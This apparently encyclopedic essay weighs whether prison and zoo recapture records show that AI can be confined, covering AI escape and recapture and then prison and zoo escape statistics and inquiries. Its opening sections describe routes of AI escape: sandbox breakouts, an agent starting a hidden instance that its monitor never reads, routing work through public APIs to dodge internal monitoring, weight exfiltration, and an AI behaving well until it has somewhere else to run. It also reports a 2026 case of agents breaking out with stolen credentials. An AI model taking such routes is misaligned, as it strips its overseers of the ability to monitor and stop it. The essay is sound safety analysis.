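# Irreversible AI escape and the absence of recapture

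## What escape, recapture and irreversibility mean

AI confinement, also called containment or boxing, means running an AI system so that it can affect the world only through channels its operators have chosen. Developers already practise a mild form of it when they test new models on isolated computers. People disagree about whether confinement could hold a system much more capable than today's. Those who think it could sometimes point to long experience with prisons and zoos, which mostly succeed in holding people who plan, bribe and lie, and animals that could kill their keepers.

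The reply to this argument is that prisons and zoos tolerate the occasional escape because most escapees are recaptured and each escape shows the keepers where their security was weak. An AI model is software, and nobody can recapture a copy of it the way police recapture a prisoner. After a serious enough escape, there might also be no second attempt in which to apply the lessons. How much this weakens the comparison depends on what counts as an escape, and people now use the word for several quite different events.

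### Weights, instances, harnesses and sandboxes

A trained AI model is a file containing a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusted until the model's output became useful. To run the model, a computer with enough specialised chips loads the weights into memory and uses them to turn incoming text into outgoing text. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough hardware can do this.

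Loading the file neither uses it up nor changes it, so thousands of machines can load the same weights at the same time. Each running copy is an instance. In the test that led to the best-known AI incident of 2026, OpenAI was running hundreds of agent instances at once in separate test environments, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. A developer who shuts down one instance leaves the others running and the file intact. The work of the stopped instance may also continue, because an instance normally keeps a record of its work in the text it is processing and in notes on a disk, and a new instance with the same notes can carry on from there.

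An instance by itself only produces text. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. It sends the model a task, the model outputs, for example, a command to run, and the harness runs the command and sends back the output. The model then chooses what to do next. A model working in this loop is an agent. It may repeat the loop hundreds of times in a single test, which is one reason the people running the test can easily overlook the few commands that matter, as *AI escaped its sandbox what does that actually mean*, an explainer for non-programmers, points out.

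Because an agent with a command line can do real damage, developers usually put it in a sandbox, which is a virtual computer. The agent can see the files on the virtual computer but not those on the real one, and the developer can limit which websites it can reach. An agent escapes the sandbox when it finds a way to interact with the surrounding system that the sandbox's designers did not intend. In practice, the agent runs some commands that let it run more commands in more places.

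In a typical setup, one group of servers holds the agent's weights and runs the model, another machine runs the harness, and a third machine carries out the agent's commands. The sandbox surrounds only that last machine. An agent that escapes the sandbox will usually reach a computer that does not hold its weights, and to copy them out it would also have to break into better-guarded machines.

### What people call an escape

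Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, thinks much of the confusion about escapes arises because many people hear the word and picture an AI copying itself to other servers and running independently of its maker. The article sorts the year's headlines into an exploited test environment, a misconfigured one, a flaw in how a coding tool trusted its host computer, and a controlled study with a decoy. None of these categories involves a copy of the weights leaving its developer. For the comparison with prisons, it is useful to sort escapes by where the weights are and who could still end the episode.

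In a breakout, an agent acts outside the environment its developer set for it while the weights stay on the developer's machines. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was a breakout by OpenAI models. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that the models used stolen credentials to enter part of the company's live systems. Each new decision such an agent makes still requires computation on the developer's machines, so a developer that notices the breakout can end it by stopping the instances involved or, if it cannot tell which they are, by no longer serving the model at all. Any ordinary program the agent has already planted on someone else's machine will keep running, so somebody still has to remove it.

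An agent can also run elsewhere on borrowed or stolen access. Its harness is small and easy to copy to a rented or hijacked computer. From there it can send requests to the developer's service over the internet, as any customer's software does, using a stolen key or paying with stolen money. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) described how human criminals already run attack agents on other people's models while the owners pay for the computing. The developer can still cut off the agent's access by cancelling the key or account, or as a last resort by closing the service to everybody. But the developer may struggle to distinguish the agent's requests from those of honest customers, and an agent with spare keys could return after each cancellation.

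*Rogue internal deployments via external APIs* describes a variant in which neither the weights nor the harness leaves the developer's computers. An agent doing internal work keeps its internal privileges but sends its requests to the company's own public API, where the monitoring of internal use does not apply. Here too, the developer controls both the harness and the API and can shut off either.

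An unauthorised instance inside the developer's own data centre is harder to spot. Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their developers, calls this a rogue internal deployment in *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*. A rogue deployment is any instance of the model running without the safety measures that its developer applies everywhere else. Suppose a company uses a strong model to help build its successors, and has a weaker, trusted model read everything the strong one does. If the strong model works on a computer that can reach its own weights, it can start another instance of itself that the trusted model never reads. Redwood Research reckons that twenty lines of simple code might be enough. The hidden instance might have only the chips the company had set aside for another job, or it might have most of the data centre.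 An employee could also start one, as could outside hackers who had got into the network but could not get the weights out.

Redwood Research expects such an instance to be much harder to prevent than theft of the weights, which are a very large file that a company can catch leaving by capping uploads. The instance is easier to end, because the company knows which building it is in and can switch off the whole building or, if necessary, destroy it. This would be reliable but very expensive.

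In weight exfiltration, a copy of the model's weights reaches hardware that the developer does not control, whether the model sent it there or a spy or hacker took it. The new holder can retrain the copy to remove its safety training. The developer's off switch works only on the developer's own machines. To stop the copy, someone has to find the machines it is on, and then those with power over them, such as a hosting company, a police force or perhaps a foreign government, have to act, which they may not want to do. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that an escaped system might shelter in a rogue state's data centre or run smaller, more efficient copies of itself on stolen computers.

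The same page gives two reasons not to take much comfort from the milder cases. The first is that data centres earn money, so their owners are reluctant to turn them off. This concerns the companies and applies to any of these events where ending the episode means closing a profitable service. The second is that a system smarter than the people overseeing it would have reason to behave well until it had somewhere else to run, so the first sign of trouble might come after the developer could no longer stop it by switching it off. This depends on a capability that the systems of 2026 may not have.

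*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026), published in October with the Hugging Face attack as its running example, proposes a similar typology of four types. Breaking in and breaking out have already happened, while full escape and infiltration by an AI insider remain hypothetical "but perhaps nearby". Breaking in means getting past a victim's security, and breaking out means getting past the controls of whoever is containing the AI. A single agent can do both within a few days, as the July attack showed. The clearest case of full escape would be an AI that exfiltrated its own weights and kept itself running. Sourbut regards ordinary computer break-ins, which cost the world trillions of dollars a year, as largely manageable, because much of the defenders' work is finding weaknesses as soon as attackers do and patching them. Much of the dispute over the comparison with prisons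 is about whether full escape could ever become manageable in that way.

### Recapture, recall and suppression

Recapture means that the keeper regains exclusive control of what escaped, so that nothing remains at large. When a prisoner is back in his cell, the guards can see that none of him is still outside. Exclusivity matters much more for a file, because it can be copied. A developer that has lost a copy of its weights still has the original, so it gains nothing by getting a copy back unless it becomes the only holder again.

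For copies, recapture means recall, in which someone finds every copy outside and deletes or secures it. Police who seize a server holding stolen weights have dealt with one copy, but they can't tell from the seizure whether the thief made another the night before. A recall therefore requires acting against each copy and having good reason to think the list of copies is complete, and a manhunt has no equivalent of the second requirement.

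A less ambitious aim is suppression, in which defenders remove copies at large, or deny them hardware, fast enough to keep them few. They do not have to show that none remain. Copies may therefore be impossible to recall but still possible to stop. Defenders might have no hope of finding every stored copy, yet be able to shut down each one that starts to run. If nobody can stop a running copy, recall has failed too, because recall would mean deleting it.

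Suppose a thief copies a model's weights onto disks, puts them in a drawer and forgets them. The developer doesn't know about the drawer, so it can't recover the copy. As far as anyone can tell, it has permanently lost exclusive control of the weights. But no instance is running, so there is nothing to stop, and nobody has suffered any harm beyond the theft. Ten years later, somebody may find the disks, rent enough chips and run the model. The ability to trace those chips and turn them off matters only once that happens.

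The stolen file also shows that losing control of a copy differs from "loss of control" as the phrase is commonly used in AI policy, though it has no settled meaning there. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* urges governments and developers to agree on a shared definition. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, a United Nations scientific panel uses the phrase for a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The *Q&A* (2026) from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, sets the threshold at the point where a model has departed so far from its authorised limits that a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain the results. The disks in the drawer do not meet either definition, since no system is acting. They would if somebody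 ran the model as an agent and then could not stop it. If the thief could still control the model, control would have passed from the developer to the thief, which is a different danger from a system that nobody directs.

How long a loss of control lasts and how much harm it does can vary independently. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades cases by both severity and persistence, from deviation to bounded loss of control to strict loss of control. Suppose an agent escapes and wipes a hospital's records, and its developer shuts it down an hour later. The harm may be irreversible even though the loss of control was fully reversed.

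Redwood Research uses "catastrophe" for an end result that the developer finds unacceptable, such as an AI amassing great power or starting a war. It classes an escape from the data centre separately, as an instrumental catastrophe, after which the terminal one becomes likely and much harder to prevent. Its reasoning is that an AI not wildly more capable than people would need a great many actions to amass power on a global scale, and each would give the safety measures another chance to catch it. Starting a rogue deployment might take very few actions, and those safety measures no longer apply afterwards. RAND adds that containment may fail if an AI system has gained control over significant resources before anyone detects the problem. An escape noticed in the first hour may therefore be a much smaller event than the same escape noticed after a month, even if the lost copy cannot be recaptured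 in either case.

### The argument in numbered form

In these terms, the argument against relying on the record of prisons and zoos runs as follows.

1. Prisons and zoos could afford escapes because most escapees came back.
2. Prisons and zoos became secure by studying many escapes.
3. Nobody can bring copied weights back.
4. Therefore the keepers of capable AI can neither afford escapes nor collect them for study.

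From this the argument concludes that the success of prisons and zoos is weaker evidence that people can confine AI than it first appears.

The claim that prisons and zoos could tolerate their escapes has two parts. The first is about how many escapees came back. The second is that the escapes were tolerable because the escapees came back, rather than because of some other factor, such as most of them doing little harm while they were out.

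The claim about study describes a learning loop in which keepers notice an escape, investigate it and change the design, and the next attempt tests the change. This works only if escapes happen repeatedly and the keepers are still in charge after each one.

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, has claimed that exfiltration cannot be reversed, meaning that copied weights cannot be recalled. This leaves open whether anyone could stop the copies or limit their number.

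The step to the fourth line introduces the idea of a first critical try, the first occasion on which a failure of confinement could not be survived or undone. If such an occasion comes, the keepers will have had no earlier failure of that kind to learn from. The word "capable" limits the step to systems that could do grave and lasting damage once outside, though the argument sets no threshold for that capability. The conclusion is also comparative, so someone could accept every line of the argument and still think, for reasons unrelated to prisons or zoos, that AI can be confined.

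## How often escaped prisoners and animals are recaptured

The first premise is that prisons and zoos could tolerate escapes because most escapees came back. Most escaped prisoners come back, often within days, although the share depends on which escapees are counted. There is much less evidence on zoo animals. Simple arithmetic helps with the separate question of whether these returns made the escapes tolerable.

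### Escaped prisoners

The best American estimate comes from *Catch 'em if you can* (Peterson, 2024), which studied 610 people who escaped from prisons and jails. It found that the authorities recaptured more than 91 percent of them within a year, and that very few stayed free for more than a few days. Peterson used logistic regression to estimate which factors changed the odds of recapture, and Cox regression to estimate which changed its speed. People who walked away from open facilities were recaptured less often and more slowly than those who broke out of secure facilities or fled while outside, for example under guard or on work release. Jail escapees were also recaptured less often and more slowly than prison escapees.

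Peterson found his cases by searching published material, which probably favours escapes that made the news. The police search hardest for those escapees, so the true share for all escapes could be lower than 91 percent. It could also be higher, because newspapers may report an escape but not a quiet recapture. Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *Jeff Mellow*, a profile of another criminologist, gives a capture rate of more than 92 percent for 611 inmates who escaped in 2009. This is apparently almost the same group Peterson studied, so the profile adds little to his evidence.

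The United States has no complete count of escaped prisoners and recaptures, and agencies define escape differently. WGCU (2023) reported that some places may record an escapee whom guards catch within minutes as an attempted escape, which removes the quickest recaptures from the statistics. Long escapes can be missing too. The blog Decision Science News analysed state escape reports and concluded that an escaped prisoner would probably be back within a day. A reader then pointed out that the data lacked Ralph Phillips, who had stayed free for months, and others suggested that he had fled a local jail, which the state reports did not cover.

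The available national figures combine escapes with absences. According to Slate, the Bureau of Justice Statistics counted 14,305 escapes from state prisons in 1993, out of 780,357 prisoners, and 6,530 escapes and absences in 1998, out of 1,100,224. The rate fell from 1.8 to 0.6 percent. The Christian Science Monitor's *Mississippi prison escape* gives a count of 2,001 for 2013, when about 1.5 million people were in prison. In 1994 the states reported 14,307 escapes and 13,346 returns. The returns equal 93 percent of the escapes, but this is not a true recapture rate because some of the people who returned that year had escaped in earlier years. From 1995 to 1998 the states took back more prisoners than they lost, so the same calculation would give a rate above 100 percent. It is safer to conclude that the number of people at large was shrinking.

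Culp (2005), in *Frequency and Characteristics of Prison Escapes in the United States*, combined national surveys from 1988 to 1998 with 88 newspaper accounts and estimated that 88.5 percent of escapes were from minimum-security facilities. About 1.4 percent of prisoners escaped each year, and about 3 percent did so at some point in their sentence.

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution obtained Georgia's warrant logs for 2009 onwards, and WABE's *Hundreds Of Georgia Inmates Escape* reported the results. Of 826 escapes, 717 were from transition centres, where inmates close to release live while they hold ordinary jobs. In the 746 cases with usable dates, more than a quarter of the inmates were back the same day, more than half were back within three days, and only 18 were still free a year later. Some log entries dated the recapture before the escape, and dozens gave no recapture date for people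 who were plainly back in prison or already on parole. The reporters found no evidence of a recapture for 36 inmates. Even if all 36 are still free, Georgia recaptured about 96 percent of the escapees.

England and Wales publish better statistics, and these look less reassuring. The prison service, HMPPS (2026), distinguishes an escape, in which the prisoner gets past a barrier or an escort, from an abscond, in which he leaves an open prison. In the year to March 2026, 4 of 14 escapees, 30 of 78 absconders and 12 of 51 prisoners who failed to return from temporary release were still at large after 30 days, about a third of the total. Some will have come back since, but the published data stop at 30 days, as a minister confirmed in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Prisoner Escapes* (2026).

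A few escaped prisoners stay free for a very long time. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Escape Offenses* (2023) examined 1,458 people federal courts sentenced for escape between 2017 and 2021. Half had been at large for more than a month, and one for about 35 years. The data don't show what share of escapees are recaptured, because they include only people the authorities caught and convicted. The long median fits Peterson's finding about open facilities, since 89 percent of the group had left a halfway house or never reported to one.

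### Escaped zoo animals

No comparable study gives a recapture rate for zoos. The blog Critter News (2008) noted that no American agency tracked zoo escapes, and that the Association of Zoos and Aquariums, which accredits zoos, required its members to report only incidents that caused injuries and did not release the records. British zoos have to record escapes by law, but the *UK Non-Native Species Pathway Action Plan* from Defra, the British environment ministry, still listed collecting those records centrally as something to look into. The plan says most zoos have a good record of recapture but doesn't give a number.

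The compiled data mostly cover which animals escape. BBC Science Focus' *The greatest zoo escapes in history* cites a Washington Post count of 134 cases in which animals left the zoo's grounds, with monkeys and apes the most likely to do so. Science Focus says the count covers 130 years of news reports, but the statistics blog FlowingData says it starts in 1990, so the period is unclear. Science Focus also describes a study of Australian zoo records from 1870 to 2010, probably Cassey and Hogg's *Escaping captivity* (2015). Birds made up almost half of the escaped vertebrates in those records, and zoos retrieved them less often than any other group.

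Keenable's *500 documented escapes, mapped where the record allows* lists 297 of 500 animals as recaptured or returned, 89 as shot or put down and 38 as never found. Software compiled these figures from web pages and nobody has checked them. They are too unreliable to calculate with, but they suggest that a zoo escape ends in the animal's death much more often than a prison escape ends in the prisoner's.

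Many escaped animals stay close to their enclosures. In 2016 a gorilla at London Zoo only reached a staff area. Keepers at the National Zoo in Washington searched for a bobcat for three days before finding her on zoo property, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ollie the bobcat is safely returned*. A cobra that escaped at the Bronx Zoo was found six days later near its enclosure, according to Discover Magazine. Other animals travel further and are still recaptured. In 1958 a sea lion swam from Ontario to Ohio, and a zookeeper took ten days to catch him. According to TIME's *See The Top 12 Zoo Escapes*, a golden eagle spent 12 days over Regent's Park in London in 1965 before a keeper lured it within reach.

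Keepers sometimes give up on getting an escaped animal back alive. The Los Angeles Times (1997) described a snake that somebody shot after rat meat had failed to lure it home. Like recapture, shooting a dangerous animal ends the threat it poses to people nearby.

Some escaped animals are never recaptured. Two flamingos flew out of a Kansas zoo in 2005. One disappeared after reaching Minnesota, and the other settled on the Gulf coast, where people were still seeing it in 2023. In 1935, more than a hundred rhesus macaques on Long Island crossed a moat on a plank that a keeper had left behind, and it is unclear whether all of them came back.

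### Why recapture works

An escaped prisoner has only one body, so the escape ends when the police recapture the prisoner. The same is true of a single escaped animal, unless it has bred in the meantime.

That body needs food and shelter, and getting them usually means meeting people. Honshu, a macaque that escaped from a Scottish wildlife park in 2024, was free for five days before somebody found him in a garden, eating food put out for birds. Police picked up one Georgia fugitive at a liquor store the day after he left his transition centre. People can also recognise an escapee. LEX 18's *How common are prison escapes in the US?* cites a 2005 study which estimated that appearing on the television programme *America's Most Wanted* multiplied a fugitive's risk of capture by seven.

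Escaped prisoners also tend to go where people know them, so police can look for them there. A Georgia prison official told reporters that recaptured inmates usually said they had gone to see a girlfriend or friends, lost track of time or got drunk, and then been too frightened to return. For animals, the familiar place is often the enclosure, where they are fed. When four lion cubs and a male got through a fence in Sydney in 2022, keepers had to tranquillise one cub, and the others went back with a little encouragement.

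Finally, other authorities help with recapture. Two Georgia prisoners who allegedly killed two guards on a transport bus in 2017 were in custody in Tennessee about 60 hours later. Much of this help takes no special effort, because a warrant stays in the files that officers check during other work. In the Sentencing Commission's data, 35 percent of captures came from a deliberate search, such as one by a fugitive task force. In another 22 percent, officers arrested someone for a new crime and then discovered the escape warrant. Routine work such as traffic stops led to 13 percent, and almost 14 percent gave themselves up.

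The surviving Kansas flamingo had only one body, and people recognised it repeatedly over 18 years. But it could feed itself and fly away from anyone who approached, and it was no danger to the public. Keepers can fail to recover an animal even when they know exactly what they have lost and roughly where it is. Recapture also depends on how hard people try. Peterson told the broadcaster Scripps News, in the article LEX 18 carried, that the few prisoners who stay free often pose no serious risk, so nobody launches a national manhunt for them. Preparation also varies. British guidance asks zoos to hold four escape drills a year, but *Up to Standard?*, an analysis of British zoo inspections, found that inspectors marked zoos as falling short of this in 41 percent of reports.

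### What recapture is worth

A short formula shows how much the keepers would lose if recapture stopped working. Let p be the chance of an escape in some period and r the share of escapees who come back. Let Ct be the harm from a temporary escape and Cp the harm from a permanent one. The expected loss is then

p × [r × Ct + (1 − r) × Cp].

Peterson's figure gives a recapture rate of r = 0.91. Nobody has measured the harm done by temporary and permanent escapes, so this example assumes 1 unit for a temporary escape and 20 for a permanent one. The expected harm per escape is then 0.91 × 1 + 0.09 × 20 = 2.71 units. Without recapture, every escape is permanent and the expected harm is 20 units, about 7.4 times as much.

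This multiplier rises as permanent escapes become more harmful, but it cannot exceed 1/(1 − r), where r is the recapture rate. For prisons with a recapture rate of 91 percent, the limit is about 11, because nine in every hundred escapes are already permanent. If recapture stopped, all hundred would be permanent, which is about 11 times as many.

The limit depends heavily on r, as the multipliers below show.

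| Share recaptured (r) | Cp is 2 × Ct | Cp is 20 × Ct | Cp is 100 × Ct | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 0.91 | 1.8 | 7.4 | 10.1 | 11.1 |
| 0.96 | 1.9 | 11.4 | 20.2 | 25 |
| 0.99 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 50.3 | 100 |

In the first row, everyone in England and Wales who was still out after 30 days counts as never recaptured, which is too pessimistic. The third row uses the Georgia logs. The last is close to Peterson's guess, in his interview with Scripps News, that the true rate is "probably pretty close to 100%". A prison system that recaptures more of its escapees would lose more if recapture were impossible.

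The formula also assumes that the escapees who come back would have done as much harm, had they stayed out, as those who do stay out. If Peterson is right that police mostly fail to catch the less dangerous ones, that assumption is false. Suppose the uncaught 9 percent do 2 units of harm each, while the other 91 percent would have done 20 each if never caught. Without recapture, total harm would then be about 17 times as large, above the limit of 11.

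Recapture also deters escapes, an effect the formula leaves out by holding p fixed. A prisoner who expects to be caught and given a longer sentence has a reason to stay. The federal escapees got an average of 12 more months in prison, and Georgia can add as much as ten years. HMPPS notes that a recaptured prisoner may also be moved to a higher-security prison. If escapes became twice as common once nobody feared recapture, the multiplier would rise from 7.4 to 14.8. The strength of the deterrent is unclear. About a quarter of the federal escapees already had a conviction for escape, and the Georgia inmates who were too scared to return feared the penalty. Animals presumably aren't deterred at all. An orangutan at the San Diego Zoo escaped three times in 1985 and again a few years later.

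Even with these corrections, the loss of recapture plausibly makes an escape tens of times worse, not thousands. Suppose someone thinks holding a capable AI is a million times as risky as holding a prisoner, and that the two are equally likely to get out. With r at 0.91 and the simple formula, the absence of recapture explains a factor of 11 at most. The remaining factor of about 90,000 has to come from the harm the AI could do outside.

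Another large reason prisons could tolerate escapes is that most escapees seem to have done little harm. The Sentencing Commission found no sign of a new crime in 64 percent of its cases, and an alleged violent crime in about 8 percent. Most of the escapees had left a halfway house, where prisoners live shortly before release. "They're going to be living beside you sooner or later," the Georgia official said of such inmates. If one of them is never caught, the effect is like an early release, and the harm may be only about twice that of a temporary escape. But if each permanent escapee had destroyed a city, no prison system could have tolerated losing nine in a hundred, however quickly the other ninety-one came back.

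Similarly, the zoologist Robert Young, writing for the University of Salford (2016) after the gorilla's escape, argued that zoos keep so many animals that a few escapes are to be expected. He added that good enclosures are "not meant to be maximum security prisons" and let animals behave naturally. He estimated 3.65 million enclosure-days a year worldwide, but his figures of 10,000 zoos with 100 enclosures each give 365 million, which strengthens his argument.

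The prison service in England and Wales accepts dozens of absconds a year from open prisons, but it holds its most dangerous inmates, the Category A prisoners whose permanent escape would do the most harm, under enough security that it almost never has to recapture one. Only two Category A prisoners have escaped from prisons or escorts in the past 29 years.

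## How prisons and zoos learned from escapes

The second premise is that prisons and zoos became secure by investigating many escapes, redesigning their security and then facing new attempts. Recapture can help, because investigators can question a recaptured prisoner and a recaptured animal can test the repaired enclosure. Prisons and zoos have both learned this way, but several of the best-known reforms followed a single embarrassing escape, and one followed an escape by a man the authorities never recaptured.

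### The loop as routine

New Zealand's prisons routinely learn from escapes. According to the New Zealand Department of Corrections' *Preventing escapes*, prison managers investigate every escape, and staff interview each recaptured prisoner to find out why he left, which physical evidence such as a hole in a fence can't show. Many of the escapees wanted to see their families or sort out a problem at home, such as a relationship breaking up. The department therefore tries to hold prisoners near home, and its staff look for such problems before a prisoner escapes to deal with them.

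The department's figures show no clear trend in escapes, although it says its escape rate has been steadily declining. There were 24 escapes in the six years to 2019, between two and six a year. Only one was a breakout from secure custody, and 18 happened under escort. With so few cases, nobody could tell from the totals whether a particular change had worked.

Pooling cases from many prisons can reveal patterns that a governor with one escape to study could hardly find. The American study of 611 escapees from 2009, which the Crime and Justice Research Alliance summarised, covered 503 incidents at 398 facilities, so most facilities contributed only one. A number of inmates had escaped soon after bad news, such as a parole denial, a new charge or a transfer to higher security. The researchers recommended more counselling and supervision at those moments.

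### George Blake and the Mountbatten report

On 22 October 1966 the Soviet spy George Blake climbed over the wall of Wormwood Scrubs prison in London, five years into a 42-year sentence. According to Foreign Office Historians' *What's the Context?* (2016), he was living in Russia fifty years later and about to turn 94. His case shows that keepers can learn a lot from an escape even without recapturing the escapee.

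Hansard's *George Blake Escape from Prison* records that two days after the escape, the Home Secretary, Roy Jenkins, ordered a review of where the prison service held its high-risk prisoners. He also asked Lord Mountbatten, a retired admiral, to lead an independent inquiry. Mountbatten reported within two months.

Fewer prisoners escaped from closed prisons in 1966 than in 1961. In the parliamentary debate on the report, recorded in Hansard (1967), Jenkins gave the number of escapes as 114 in 1961, 93 in 1964, 78 in 1965 and 86 in 1966. He was worried that security had been bad for a long time, so that sooner or later the escapees would include someone important to the state or dangerous to the public. The escape of one spy led to a reform on a scale that dozens of escapes a year had not.

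Mountbatten also examined other notorious escapes of the previous three years. Before one, somebody had copied the prison's keys and tried the copies in the locks. In another, prisoners travelling by coach had keys to their own handcuffs. Frank Mitchell, who escaped from Dartmoor during the inquiry, had been visiting two pubs, taking taxis back to the prison, and buying budgerigars in a nearby village. The governor, his deputy, the chaplain and the medical officer had all written long reports on Mitchell, apparently without knowing any of this.

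The report made 52 recommendations. One group covered sorting prisoners into security categories, with Category A as the highest. Jenkins said officials weighed how likely a prisoner was to attempt an escape and how serious the consequences would be if he succeeded. These are roughly the two quantities one multiplies to calculate an expected loss. He added that Category A would mean something only if officials used it sparingly, so some "pretty ugly characters" would have to go in Category B.

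Another group of recommendations concerned the outer wall. Victorian builders had designed the prisons to hold people in their cells, and later governments let them out for much of the day without rebuilding the perimeter. The Home Office surveyed the walls of every closed prison and began installing floodlights and electronic alarms. Officers with dogs and pocket radios patrolled at night, and control rooms got direct radio links to the police. By February 1967 these links were working at 36 establishments, and the Home Office was acting on 46 of the recommendations. The other six had to wait for a new maximum-security prison.

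Nobody needed to catch Blake to do any of this. But Quintin Hogg, speaking for the Conservative opposition in the same debate, pointed out that Parliament still did not know who had got Blake out, how well organised they were, what route they took or where he was. Mountbatten had not investigated beyond the prison because the hunt was a matter for the police. Hogg thought this a serious omission, because in his view professional organisations outside had rescued nearly all the escapees Mountbatten discussed. He blamed the inquiry's terms of reference, though Jenkins doubted that any inquiry could have quickly published what the police knew about Blake's whereabouts. If Blake had been recaptured, investigators could at least have questioned him.

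The inquiry also considered escape methods that nobody had yet used. Time's *Great Britain* reported that Mountbatten's committee imagined low-flying helicopters picking up prisoners, and an accomplice supplying a jet pack to get a prisoner over the wall. Some of the reforms predated the escape. Jenkins said that his department had already been working on better categories and had decided to build the maximum-security prison before the inquiry began.

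### Whitemoor and Parkhurst

On 9 September 1994 six Category A prisoners, all classed as exceptional risks, escaped from Whitemoor prison. The next day, according to the London Review of Books, the Home Secretary asked Sir John Woodcock, a former chief inspector of police forces, to explain the escape and recommend how to avoid another. Woodcock's findings reached Parliament on 19 December. Fifteen days later three prisoners, two of them in Category A, escaped from Parkhurst on the Isle of Wight and were free for five days.

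The next attempt came before the lessons of the last one had spread. General Sir John Learmont investigated Parkhurst as part of a wider review. He found that staff there had disregarded the prison service's security manual and neglected the most basic measures, according to what the Home Secretary, Michael Howard, told Parliament (Hansard, 1995). In the same debate, Jack Straw, for the Labour opposition, quoted Learmont's finding that geophones, which detect ground vibrations, would have prevented the escape. An inspection of Parkhurst had so worried the chief inspector of prisons that he wrote to the head of the prison service before leaving the building. He apparently did so a few months before the escape, though the date printed in Hansard is later than the debate.

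Tes' *Inquiry blames inadequate staff training for break-outs* reported that around 100 governor-grade staff, any of whom might have been temporarily in charge of a prison, had no training in managing serious incidents.

More written instructions might not have helped. Straw cited Learmont's estimate that a typical local prison would have received 72,000 sheets of paper from headquarters in 83 working days. Parkhurst's governor regularly spent more than 50 hours a week on paperwork, which left him two or three hours to walk around the prison.

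Learmont made 127 recommendations, about half of which endorsed work the service had already finished, begun or planned. By January 1999 Straw, by then Home Secretary, had accepted 118 of them at least in part, as he said in Hansard (1999), and the service had issued a revised security manual. Whitemoor had changed faster. When Learmont and Woodcock went back to check, they found a "sea change for the better", according to a written answer in Hansard (1995).

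One of Learmont's main proposals was to hold the most dangerous inmates in a single prison. Mountbatten had proposed the same thing in 1966, and Jenkins had accepted it, but the government dropped the plan after another report in 1968. Straw declined it again in 1999 because security for Category A prisoners had improved so much. The later record supports his decision. Eight Category A prisoners escaped from Whitemoor and Parkhurst in four months, while only two have escaped in the whole of England and Wales in the past 29 years. This comparison exaggerates the improvement because it starts from an unusually bad few months, but it suggests that an inquiry can find a real weakness and still recommend a remedy that turns out to be unnecessary.

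### Did the inquiries reduce escapes?

Straw credited the two inquiries with a significant drop in escapes. Readers can check this against the yearly totals in the Ministry of Justice's *Public protection* (2025), because they list escapes separately from absconds.

| Year to March | Escapes | Absconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 125 | 956 |
| 1997 | 131 | 1,115 |
| 1998 | 105 | 1,056 |
| 2004 | 49 | 1,301 |
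| 2011 | 12 | 235 |
| 2025 | 12 | 57 |

Escapes fell by about 90 percent over the whole period, but they rose in the first full year after Learmont reported, and the last full-year total before Straw spoke was still 105. The decline may have begun before the report. In an October 1995 letter to the Home Office, printed in The Independent, a defender of the prison service's record wrote that escapes had already fallen. He conceded that the number did not reflect how serious the Whitemoor and Parkhurst escapes were.

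Comparing escapes with absconds from open prisons helps to separate the possible causes. Open prisons have no secure perimeter, so walls and alarms cannot explain a fall in absconding. Between 1996 and 2004, escapes fell by 61 percent while absconds rose by 36 percent. Prisoners evidently still wanted to leave, so better security is a plausible reason for the fall in escapes. After 2004, both fell steeply. A broader change, such as more careful selection of prisoners for open prisons, may have contributed, and the totals cannot show how much of the later fall in escapes was due to security.

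Prisons did become very good at preventing escapes from inside. HMPPS recorded none in the year to March 2026. All 14 escapes that year happened under escort, and contractors lost only one prisoner in about 54,000 journeys. Since 2005, no year has had more than four escapes from inside a prison.

The evidence that Mountbatten's reforms worked is weaker. There were 125 escapes in 1996, compared with 86 from closed prisons in 1966. The 1996 total includes escapes from escorts, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they don't suggest that the reforms permanently reduced the number of escapes. The reforms may still have changed who escaped, which was the purpose of the categories.

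### The Clinton escape

Richard Matt and David Sweat, both convicted of murder, escaped from the Clinton Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison in northern New York, on 6 June 2015. According to the Associated Press' *Investigation finds major security lapses in prison breakout*, searchers shot Matt dead on 26 June, 30 miles west of the prison. Police later wounded and captured Sweat. A New York State Assembly member's statement, *O'Donnell Statement Regarding the Inspector General Report on Clinton Escape*, put the cost of the manhunt at $23 million.

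Sweat's survival helped the investigators. A year later, the state's Inspector General, Catherine Leahy Scott, published a 150-page report that drew on extensive interviews with Sweat, staff and other inmates, according to WAMC's *Inspector General Releases Scathing Report On Prison Escape* (2016). Scott found that Sweat had spent 85 nights out of his cell, working in the tunnels under the prison, as the Lake Oconee Breeze's *On one-year anniversary of dramatic prison break* (2016) reported. The officers who counted the inmates each night never noticed he was gone, so the number probably came from Sweat rather than from the prison's records.

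Leahy Scott could have found most of the other failures without him. WSHU's *Report Finds Multiple Failings Led To 2015 Prison Break* (2016) explained that the rules already required routine searches of staff belongings, but nobody had carried them out. This let Joyce Mitchell, a prison employee, smuggle in some of the tools. Leahy Scott could also interview Mitchell.

The legislator, Daniel O'Donnell, thought the problems extended beyond Clinton. He said that biased internal investigations had contributed to a pattern of failed oversight, and he proposed an independent ombudsman. If he was right, the department had been investigating its failures without learning much from them. It is harder to establish how much changed afterwards. The Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Ten Years Later* credits the Inspector General's report with driving major reforms, but it is a notice for an event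 that the Inspector General's office was hosting.

### Animals that escaped twice

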